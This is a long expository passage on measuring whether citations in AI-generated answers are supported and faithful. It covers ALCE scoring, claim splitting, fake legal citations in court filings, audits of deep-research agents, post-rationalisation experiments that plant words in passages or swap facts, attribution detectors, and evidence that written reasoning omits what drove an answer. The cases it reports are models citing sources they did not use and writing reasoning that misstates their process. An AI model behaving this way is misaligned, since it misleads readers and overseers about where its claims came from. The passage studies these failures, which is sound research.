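Two of the three statements pass, so recall is 2/3. Precision is also 2/3, because a citation for an unsupported statement scores 0. If the assistant had also cited the sensor table for the first statement, that citation would be irrelevant, since the table contains no limits and the manual page supports the statement on its own. Precision would drop to 2/4 while recall stayed at 2/3.

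The cited passages must be read together to check a statement such as "pump 14 needs a new seal", which rests on both the manual page and the sensor table. Removing either one leaves the statement unsupported, so both citations count as relevant. But if one passage supports a whole statement and a second supports only half of it, the second counts as irrelevant, even though many readers would welcome it.

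Gao and colleagues point out that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the first retrieved passage as its answer and citing it. ALCE therefore grades correctness and fluency as well.

### How splitting changes the score

The assistant could have written one sentence: "Pump 14 vibrates at 7.8 mm/s, above the limit of 7 mm/s, so replace its seal within 30 days." ALCE would treat this as a single statement and give it a recall of 0, because the cited documents don't support the deadline. An evaluator could also split the sentence into five claims: the limit, the reading, that the reading exceeds the limit, the need for a new seal, and the deadline. If the assistant cites both documents throughout, recall is 4/5. The same content with the same error has now scored 0, 2/3 and 4/5, and none of these scores shows that the error is in the deadline, which the engineer will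 use to schedule the repair.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured this effect on real text. They took biographies of 500 people from each of 12 language models, split them into subclaims with several methods, and computed FActScore, the percentage of subclaims that a reference source supports. The same biographies received different FActScores depending on the splitting method. The coarsest method produced an average of 20.0 subclaims per biography that followed from the original sentence, and the finest produced 42.3.

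Splitting can also introduce claims that aren't in the text. A method based on grammatical parsing turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", and only 86% of its subclaims followed from the original sentences. Other methods built up a sentence one detail at a time, so one wrong detail could make several subclaims false. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any subclaim that the original sentence doesn't support.

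People and models disagree about where one claim ends and the next begins. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims. Such differences may matter little within a single evaluation. *VetScore* (2026), a method for scoring veterinary answers with citations, split 11 of 120 segments incorrectly, and correcting them changed the score by an average of only 0.006 over the whole sample. The problem is larger when someone compares scores from two evaluations that split text differently.

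Results are mixed on whether splitting a claim into subclaims makes the verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain, at two to four times the cost. *CREDENCE* (2026) found gains on all five of its benchmarks, ranging from 0.2 percentage points on claims that were already simple to 25.8 on dense scientific ones. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helps when each subclaim comes with its own evidence. When every subclaim came with the evidence for the whole claim, splitting made almost no difference on one dataset and worsened the results on another.

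Leaving compound claims whole is also risky. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers tended to accept multi-part statements on partial evidence. Such a checker might pass the one-sentence version of the pump advice because the documents support most of it, which would make the score 1 instead of 0.

### Invented, unsupporting and missing citations

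A citation may point to a source that doesn't exist or to a real source that doesn't support the claim, and some claims have no citation at all. Looking up a source is enough to show that it was invented, but a person or a program has to read a real source to find out whether it supports the claim. A missing citation lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a coma lasted, and the answer is three months. The answer contains five citations, but they are all attached to the word "novel" or to the book's title. The average score for those citations could be perfect even though the one fact the user asked for has no citation.

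Invented references are best documented in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other invented content. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). On 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Lee (2026) reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month.

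These totals can only rise, so they are a poor guide to the current trend. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, already more than the 526 in all of 2025. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, describes research showing that the number worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if cases peaked early in the year. The database also covers only what courts noticed and wrote about, and Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that there are necessarily more fake citations than these.

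The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors in such filings, according to a summary in Legal Reader. In 53% of them, the cited case did not exist. Another 26% misdescribed a real case, and 20% attributed words to a judge that are not in the opinion. A lookup in a case-law database would catch the first group but not the other two, which make up nearly half of the known errors. Their true share is probably higher, because an opposing lawyer can discover in a minute that a case does not exist but has to read a real one to see that the filing misdescribes it.

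Courts have made the same mistake in their own documents. On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed a judge in Mississippi from a case about teaching restrictions because of a temporary restraining order. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the order cited an appellate decision that does not exist, quoted legislative text that was never enacted, and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The district court acknowledged that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool, but called the errors clerical.

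### What audits have found

Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the sources cited by their ChatGPT and GPT-4 systems did not fully support around 50% of the answers on ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations. The same year, Liu and colleagues found that the cited sources fully supported roughly half of the sentences from AI search engines.

Legal research tools, which retrieve from curated collections of law, did better but still hallucinated often. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes rates of 17% to 33% from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues.

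The most detailed recent figures concern deep-research agents, systems that run many web searches and write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built such an agent at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and ran it with 14 models. For each citation, they tested whether the link opened, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether the page supported the facts in the claim. A language model judged the last two. These are the results for six of the models.

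| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Dead or invented links are now a small problem for models with a search tool. Their citations nearly always lead to a real page about the right subject, which makes it harder to notice when the page doesn't support the claim. Even at the best rate in the table, where each claim has a 77% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims has a 7% chance of being fully supported if the failures are independent.

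When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and on-topic sources stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload. This is a reasonable guess, but two models are limited evidence, and the drop was much larger for GPT-5.4.

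The exact percentages warrant caution. The researchers tested their own agent, so the figures don't describe the vendors' finished products, and newer models have since come out. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, so it may have checked some pages against claims they weren't meant to support. The sample size is also unclear. The paper gives a total of 130 queries, but several of its success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 queries but possible with 30.

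Other audits have produced quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from two. On DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. DRACO's heaviest penalties apply to medicine and law.

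The tasks, systems and scoring rules all changed between the 94% and 65% results, so the difference doesn't show a decline over the year. Unsupported claims were still common in deep-research reports across the recent audits. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) also describes the citation recall of current systems as poor, and traces the errors to the components that introduce them.

### How reliable the checkers are

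Nearly all of these figures depend on a model's judgement of support, so that judgement needs checking too. Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's entailment model with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.698 for citation recall and 0.525 for citation precision. The model agreed with the human labels on 85.1% of the recall judgements and 77.6% of the precision judgements.

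A checker that misjudges one statement in seven can still give an accurate average, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. For the basic ChatGPT system on one set of questions, human annotators measured citation recall at 74.7%, and ALCE's checker measured it at 75.3%. This is close enough for comparing systems, but the checker is much less useful to a reader who wants to know whether a source supports one particular claim.

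The automatic and human average scores also diverge when developers use the checker to choose answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. The automatic score rose by 8.6 points, to 83.9%, but the human score rose by only 4.6 points, to 79.3%. Part of the apparent improvement came from picking answers that the checker had overrated.

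A checker may work on one kind of text and fail on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic scorers against human labels from several datasets. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a scorer gives a randomly chosen supported claim a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

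The table shows three of the eight. The first is a standard entailment model. The second, BERTScore, measures how similar two texts are in meaning, not whether one implies the other. The third is MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents.

| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.904 | 0.692 | 0.884 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.852 |
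| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.822 | 0.838 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.565 | 0.569 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.800 | 0.793 | 0.791 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but barely better than chance on LFQA. Long evidence may explain the drop, since the LFQA passages run to about 320 words, although letting the model read twice as much text at once did not help. Long answers alone don't explain it, because the same model came first on HAGRID, where the answers are also long but the evidence consists of short quotations. On ExpertQA, no scorer exceeded 0.618.

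Ding and colleagues found that no scorer stayed close to the best one on all four of the main datasets (HAGRID served as a separate test). When they chose the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.172 lower than that of the best scorer for that dataset. Always using MiniCheck reduced this gap to 0.044, so a purpose-built checker is a sensible, though not a safe, default when no human labels are available. The audit compared judgements on single claims and did not test whether a poor choice of scorer would change the ranking of whole systems.

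Using a large language model as the judge avoided the worst failures. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets, at about a hundred times the cost, but 15% of the sampled items had no usable score. Agreement between such judges is weak evidence that they are right, because two models can make the same mistakes. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled the same 160 items, their kappa was 0.832 with each other but about 0.47 with the human labels. The audit's advice is to label a sample of the target material by hand before choosing a checker. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's verdicts, which is enough to reveal a badly broken judge but not a bias of a few points.

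Entailment models can miss a plain contradiction. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact, typically a date, in the passages a model had retrieved. In 35 cases the model still gave the original value and cited a passage that now contained a different one. The entailment model should have rejected these claims, but on average it scored them higher (0.329) than the claims that agreed with the edited passages (0.214). In the pump example, the equivalent error would be accepting "7.8 mm/s" when the cited table reads 5.2.

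### What a passed check leaves open

Even a perfect checker would only establish whether a statement follows from the cited text. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to separate measures, so a statement that accurately repeats a false reading from a loose sensor would still count as supported.

The source may also be out of date. The AIS test interprets a statement relative to a time, so that "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" has a definite meaning, but the test does not require a recent source. If the manufacturer has lowered the limit to 6 mm/s since it printed the manual, the assistant's first statement is wrong even though the manual supports it.

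A statement can also pass this test regardless of who or what wrote the source. The Mississippi order was a real court order, but it described an appellate decision that does not exist. A legal research tool that retrieved the order and repeated this description would have produced a supported statement with a working citation. The reader would have had to look up the appellate decision to discover the problem. Dechert's article mentions a similar order from Oklahoma, in which a judge who had used ChatGPT for research cited two cases that do not exist.

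Some true and useful statements do not appear in any source. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes and ask whether these support a total of 558 minutes for the trilogy. The sum is correct, but a reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. A checker that examines one passage at a time will reject the total, while one that combines the passages may accept it without testing the assumption. The pump advice has the same weakness. If the manual's limit applies to vibration at the casing but the sensor is on the bearing, the conclusion does not follow, even though each document is accurate.

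Finding that a cited source supports a statement does not show that the model used that source. The model may have answered from what it learned in training and added a citation that happens to agree.

### When support is enough

Some readers don't see any of this as a serious objection. Gao and colleagues list easy verification first among the benefits of citations. On this view, a reader who finds the claim on the cited page and trusts the page doesn't need to know how the AI produced the sentence.

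Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage that did not produce the claim lacks "confirmatory power". This argument seems too strong for a single fact in a reliable source, such as the Moon's diameter in a fact sheet. It is more convincing when sources conflict. If five studies find that a treatment fails and one finds that it works, a system that writes "it works" and then looks for a matching page will find one. The citation is correct, but a reader who checks it won't see the five studies that contradict it.

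The reply therefore holds best when a reader needs one definite fact, opens the source, and can judge whether it is reliable and complete on that point. Examples are a journalist checking a date and a lawyer reading a cited opinion before filing a brief. The lawyer does not need to know how the sentence was produced, because the court will only ask whether the opinion exists and supports the argument.

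The case for trusting cited answers is weaker for someone who doesn't open the citations, because audits show that real pages often fail to support the claims attached to them. It fails for a factory manager who wants the assistant to schedule repairs unattended, because checking today's advice against today's documents does not show whether future advice will follow the readings.

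## Whether the cited source produced the statement

A factory manager who lets an AI maintenance assistant schedule repairs needs to know whether the documents it cites affect its advice. To find out, someone has to change the documents, run the model again and see whether the advice changes, because comparing the advice with the documents can't show whether they affected it.

A citation is faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the claim, and causally affected it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 paper, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the causal condition is abstract and derive two more concrete requirements from it. If the relevant information in the cited document is altered, the model should either change its statement or arrive at it in some other way. If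 adding irrelevant text to the context leaves the answer unchanged, the citations should also stay the same. Failing either requirement is evidence that a citation is unfaithful, though an unfaithful citation can still meet both.

### Planting an answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the requirement about irrelevant text and left the first one to later work. They used Command R+, a 2024 model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, along with five passages of about 100 tokens each per question.

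The model answered the question and attached citations to short spans of its answer, typically about four tokens long. The researchers then appended one of these spans to a passage that the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. If the model cited the altered passage for the same span, they counted this as post-rationalisation.

In one test, the researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then added an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with the actor's name inserted at the end, and ran the question again. This time the model cited passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon article.

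| Passage that received the span | Trials | Span reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before, for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is a share of the trials in which the old span reappeared, all of which the researchers had set up to provoke the behaviour, so it doesn't mean that 57% of citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. As a share of all 702 trials, the figure is 39%.

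Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered passages might contain the answer. In the 273 cases behind the 57%, the span reappeared 57 times when the model was given only the altered passage and 111 times when it was given all the passages it had originally cited. They had expected almost none in the first condition and many more in the second. The difference suggests that most altered passages didn't contain the claim, but the low number for the original passages shows how much the model's answers vary when the context changes.

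### A run without the planted words

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a control. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and required exactly one citation per sentence. From each sentence they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and appended them to an uncited passage. The model then answered again, and they checked whether the sentence that best matched the original now cited the altered passage.

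When the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

The control is a run on the same context without the planted words. Subtracting its result gives the effect of planting:

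effect = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words absent).

If the model had retrieved the planted passage but not cited it, the second term is always zero. Removing the four words restores the original context, and a model that always takes the most probable token then repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage. Nothing is therefore subtracted from the raw rate. On Natural Questions, 52 of 371 claims (14.0%) moved to the planted passage. The rate was 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, which are also based on Wikipedia, but only 2.9% on RAGTruth, which has web passages and longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't say which of these differences explains the gap, and they warn against treating a rate from one dataset as a property of the model.

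The control, which leaves out the planted words, makes a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited 58 of 69 such passages (84%) somewhere in its answer when the words were planted. It cited all 69 without the planted words, because the researchers had picked passages that it already cited. If only citations on the matching sentence count, the numbers are 9 of 69 with the planted words and none without.

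The control therefore does not overturn the 57%. That figure comes from passages that the model had not cited before, so the control would subtract little or nothing from it, provided that Command R+ gives the same answer to the same input. The 55% for passages already cited elsewhere would be doubtful if Wallat and colleagues had counted citations anywhere in the answer, but they describe counting only those for the planted span.

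Khan and Bhuyan's results cast doubt on discarding trials in which the span fails to reappear. In their control runs, with nothing planted, the four words still came back in 60–74% of answers because the model tended to repeat itself. They therefore score every trial, and the comparable figure for Command R+ is 39%. Some of the remaining gap between 39% and 14% may come from the citation format. Command R+ could add the planted passage to a list of citations, as it did with Nixon's address, whereas Qwen had to replace the original citation. The models and prompts also differed, so the two numbers don't measure the same quantity.

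A stricter control would append four unrelated words to the same passage. Without it, some of the 14% could result from editing the passage at all, regardless of which words were added. The models cited an unedited passage from another question in only 17 of 7,625 control trials, which is some evidence that this effect is small. That evidence is limited because models are more likely to cite a relevant passage than a random one.

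Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge another possible explanation for their results. The planted passage contains words from the answer, so a model told to use only the passages may be following instructions when it cites that one. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits. The planted fragment about Ledger breaks off before it names the role, but the passage is about the Joker, so a reader could easily infer the role.

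The same study tested whether training models to find correct answers improves their citations. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. On Natural Questions, their rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, against 14.0% for the original model. Only one of the 12 comparisons across the four datasets was statistically significant, and in that one R-Search did worse than the original model (5.9% against 2.9% on RAGTruth).

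It isn't surprising that the study detected no improvement, because none of the rewards depended on citations. The study could reliably detect only changes of at least about seven percentage points, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also received five fixed passages instead of running their own searches.

### Changing a fact in the passages

Planting tests how a model chooses a citation but doesn't show where it got the answer. Qwen may well have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then cited the cartoon because the words matched. A researcher can find where the answer came from by using passages that contradict the model's parametric memory.

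In their November 2026 study, Abbas and colleagues looked for a value, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false value and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original, it had relied on parametric memory. They dropped questions that contained the value and the 19–24% of cases in which the new answer gave neither value.

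An engineer could run this test on the maintenance assistant, which gave the vibration limit as 7 mm/s and cited the manual. The engineer would change the limit on the manual page to 9 mm/s, leave pump 14's reading at 7.8 mm/s and ask again what the pump needs.

| Output after the change | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| The limit is 9 mm/s, so pump 14 does not need a new seal. | The page affected both the limit and the advice. |
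| The limit is 7 mm/s, so replace the seal. | The limit came from parametric memory. |
| The limit is 9 mm/s. Replace the seal. | The page affected the limit, but the advice did not follow from it. |
| The manual gives 9 mm/s, but the usual limit is 7 mm/s. | The model detected a conflict. |

Abbas and colleagues compare only the stated values, but the manager would care more about the advice. The third output is the worrying one because its citation for the limit is faithful.

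The engineer should change only the seal limit, because replacing every "7" in the context would also turn the reading of 7.8 into 9.8. That is above the new limit, so the advice to replace the seal would be correct and the engineer would learn nothing from the test. If the same page gives the bearing limit of 9 mm/s, 8.5 is a better false value for the seal than 9, because a 9 in the answer could have come from the bearing rule. Since the assistant picks some tokens at random, the engineer should run the test several times.

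Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for longer answers.

| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% (6 of 498) |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% (27 of 417) |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% (38 of 456) |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% (35 of 426) |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% (56 of 420) |
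| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% (70 of 446) |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, though the differences between the three largest are less certain. The model family mattered at least as much, since the Llama model relied on memory almost twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size.

The citations did not show which claims came from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. When the edited passages put the start of the Seljuk Empire in 1866, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the correct year, 1037, but cited two of the passages. The same model also followed an edited passage that said 1967 and wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on 29 June 1967, which is obviously false.

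These rates depend on how far the false value is from the true one. When the researchers moved a year by two to five years, the rates were 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14-billion one. When they moved it by 120 to 200 years, the rates rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The test therefore partly measures a model's resistance to implausible numbers, which is often good judgement. An engineer who changed the limit to 700 mm/s would learn very little about how the model handles an ordinary manual page.

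In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave both the false value and the one from memory, and objected to the source. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as using the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

An earlier version of the experiment overstated reliance on memory because the researchers had edited the text of the passages but not the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the true year, and a model that copied it was counted as relying on memory. After the researchers fixed this, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

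The results cover open models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, and mostly concern dates and other numbers. On two datasets with fewer such values, the test found only three and four claims from memory, too few to draw firm conclusions. A claim is labeled as coming from memory if the model keeps making it after the passage is edited, but a model might have used the original passage and still reject the altered one. Three annotators judged 120 answers from the largest Qwen model without seeing the labels, and their majority verdict matched the label 83% of the time.

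### Why entailment checks miss the difference

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims that the model drew from memory, without rerunning it on edited passages. They measured each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages.

Entailment models did no better than guessing, which would score 0.5. The main one scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six language models, and three others did about as badly. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation itself, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, and the citation then passes the support check.

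This argument is right about ordinary use, where the page and the model's memory usually agree, so even a perfect entailment model could not tell which of them produced the statement.

It doesn't fully explain the experiment, though, where the claims from memory contradicted the edited pages and the entailment models missed the changed numbers. A better entailment model would do well in the experiment but still fail in ordinary use.

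### What removing a passage measures

Context attribution methods estimate how much each part of the context affected an output. The simplest, leave-one-out, computes the probability of the model's answer with all the passages in the context, then removes one passage and computes it again. The drop in probability is that passage's contribution.

ContextCite (2024) removes many random combinations of passages and fits a simple model that predicts the answer's probability from the passages that remain. Each passage's weight in the simple model is taken as its contribution to the answer. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite with 64 combinations per claim on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and got an AUROC of 0.507. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims and at most 0.667 on any model tested.

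These methods perform poorly here because a source may contribute little to an answer's probability even when the model took the answer from it. Suppose a service bulletin in the context also gives the seal limit as 7 mm/s. Removing the manual page barely changes the probability of "7", even if the model took the number from that page, because the bulletin still supplies it. Parametric memory can supply it too. Changing the page to 9 mm/s, rather than deleting it, forces the model to choose between two answers.

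The low scores don't make the methods useless, because their developers built them to find influential passages, not to tell whether a statement came from a passage or from the model's memory. Other methods use the model's internal activity. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents MIRAGE, which finds the answer tokens that are sensitive to the context and pairs them with the documents that contributed to them. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja et al. identified some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that retrieve facts from the context and others that store facts about entities, and used them to trace where knowledge came from. Abbas and colleagues did not test any method that uses attention or other internal activity, so such methods may do better.

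### What the model knew and what it used

The best detectors in the comparison examined only the token that carried the disputed value. They compute the model's probabilities at that position with and without the retrieved passages in the context. If the probabilities differ a lot, the value probably came from the passages, but if they barely differ, the model could have produced it from memory.

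Suppose the model gives "7" a probability of 0.90 without the manual and 0.97 with it. The manual added little, so the claim looks suspicious. If the company had an unusual limit of 6.3 mm/s, the probability of "6.3" might rise from 0.02 to 0.95, which suggests that the answer came from the manual. Abbas and colleagues instead compare entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when concentrated on a few. Another version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li et al., 2026) uses the same divergence to find which sentences in the context matter to an answer.

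| What the detector measures | Mean AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Change at the disputed token, with and without passages | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change, over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Largest drop from removing one passage | 0.61 |
| Entailment | 0.51 |

An AUROC of 0.79 means that the detector ranks such a pair of claims correctly about four times out of five. Averaging over a sentence weakens the signal because only one of the dozen or so tokens contains the value. In practice, the relevant token is not known in advance. When the detector checked every number in the answer, its AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

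Abbas and colleagues then divided this model's claims by whether it could produce the value without any passages. It could for 220 claims, and in 29 of these (13.2%) it kept that value after the edit. In the other 191 it followed the edited passage, even though it had the true value in memory. It could not produce the value for the remaining 205 claims, and only 2.9% of those came from memory.

The detector mostly separates claims the model could make without the source from claims it couldn't. Among the former, where the origin is hardest to determine, the AUROC was only 0.65. A model can take a claim from the source even if it could have made the claim without it.

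A statement may not always have a single origin. When the manual and the model's memory both give 7 mm/s, either could be enough to produce the answer, just as either sensor reading was enough to produce the database result. The substitution test shows which one the assistant follows when they differ. This is more useful for the factory manager to know, because the assistant has to follow the manual when the manufacturer changes the limit.

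### When a warning is worth giving

A system could use the detector to put a warning on suspicious citations. Each correct warning prevents a reader from being misled about a claim's origin, and each false one casts doubt on a sound citation. Let the cost of a false warning be 1 and the cost of missing a claim from memory be c. If the detector's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, is p, then the average gain per warning is

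p·c − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1.

This is positive only if p > 1/(1 + c). If a missed claim and a false warning are equally bad, c is 1 and more than half of the warnings must be correct. If a missed claim is three times as bad, c is 3 and more than a quarter must be correct.

No detector setting reached a precision of one half on any of the six models. The best was 0.45, on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so if a false warning is as bad as a missed claim from memory, warnings did more harm than good at every setting. The main obstacle is that claims from memory are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 25% of the rest. It would give 56 correct warnings and 230 false ones, a precision of about 20%.

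False and missed warnings may not deserve equal weight. A false warning only sends a reader to check a good citation, while a missed one leaves a false account of where the claim came from. When a missed warning counted three times as much as a false one, warnings reduced the total weighted error by 32% on the largest Qwen model, but by 7% or less on the others, including three models with no reduction. When it counted five times as much, the reduction on the largest model reached 46%, but the system had to flag 35% of the claims. A hospital might accept that many warnings, but users of an ordinary search engine would probably start to ignore them.

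### How one model decides to cite

Another approach is to find the parts of a model that produce the citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model with the highest rate in the substitution experiment. They gave it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant sentence ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") or a random sentence of the same form, and told it to cite the sentence only if it was relevant.

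They then used activation patching, which copies the activity of one internal component from one run into the other. To measure the effect, they compared the model's scores for two possible next tokens after the answer, an opening bracket (which starts a citation) and a full stop:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Each term is the bracket's score minus the full stop's score. "Clean" is the run with the relevant sentence, and "corrupted" is the run with the random one. When the researchers copy a component's activity from the clean run into the corrupted run, a result of 1 means that the component fully restored the tendency to cite, and 0 means it had no effect.

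The model's early layers match the name in the document with the name in the question. The question is worded identically in both runs, yet changing the internal activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Many components in the middle layers then contribute, and corrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite. The activity at the answer token was not among the most important influences, though it should have been if the citation depended on how the model had used the document to answer. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the decision to cite can run in parallel with producing the answer and rely on shallow cues such as matching names.

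They also restored more than 90% of missing citations by strengthening the relevant components by 20%, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct.

The parallel process is still a hypothesis, because the researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers and so could not check how far the two processes overlap. Their comparison also could not separate the effect of naming the right country from the effect of containing the answer, because the relevant sentence did both and the random one did neither. A sentence such as "Uganda exports coffee" would have helped, because it names the right country without answering the question. The main experiments used one model and one short document at a time. When the researchers applied the same adjustment to questions that require several documents, the share of answers with exactly the right citations rose from 0.1% to 2.4%,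 a large relative gain but still a very low share.

### Whether written reasoning is a record

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The maintenance assistant might write that the limit is 7 mm/s, that pump 14 reads 7.8 mm/s and that the seal therefore needs replacing. The model generates this reasoning token by token, like any other output, even though it looks like the trace that the manager wants.

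Fairly strong evidence shows that such text can leave out what influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which subtle hints in the prompt changed reasoning models' answers, but the written reasoning did not faithfully reflect this. Wang adds evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer before writing much of the reasoning that follows. Search agents have a similar problem. According to Khan and Bhuyan, the 2025 study VERITAS found that the reasoning of Search-R1 and ReSearch did not always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their answers.

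Written reasoning can still affect the answer, because it becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next tokens. The size of this effect varies between tasks, and researchers can measure it by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The engineer's edit to the manual can also test whether the reasoning affects the answer. If the assistant writes that 7.8 is below the new limit of 9 mm/s but still recommends a new seal, its written comparison did not determine its advice.

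## Finding training text that matches an output

Editing the retrieved documents can show that an answer came from parametric memory, but not which training text it came from. The most direct way to find that text is to search the training data for the answer's words. Scanning trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the text has to be sorted beforehand.

### An index of every position

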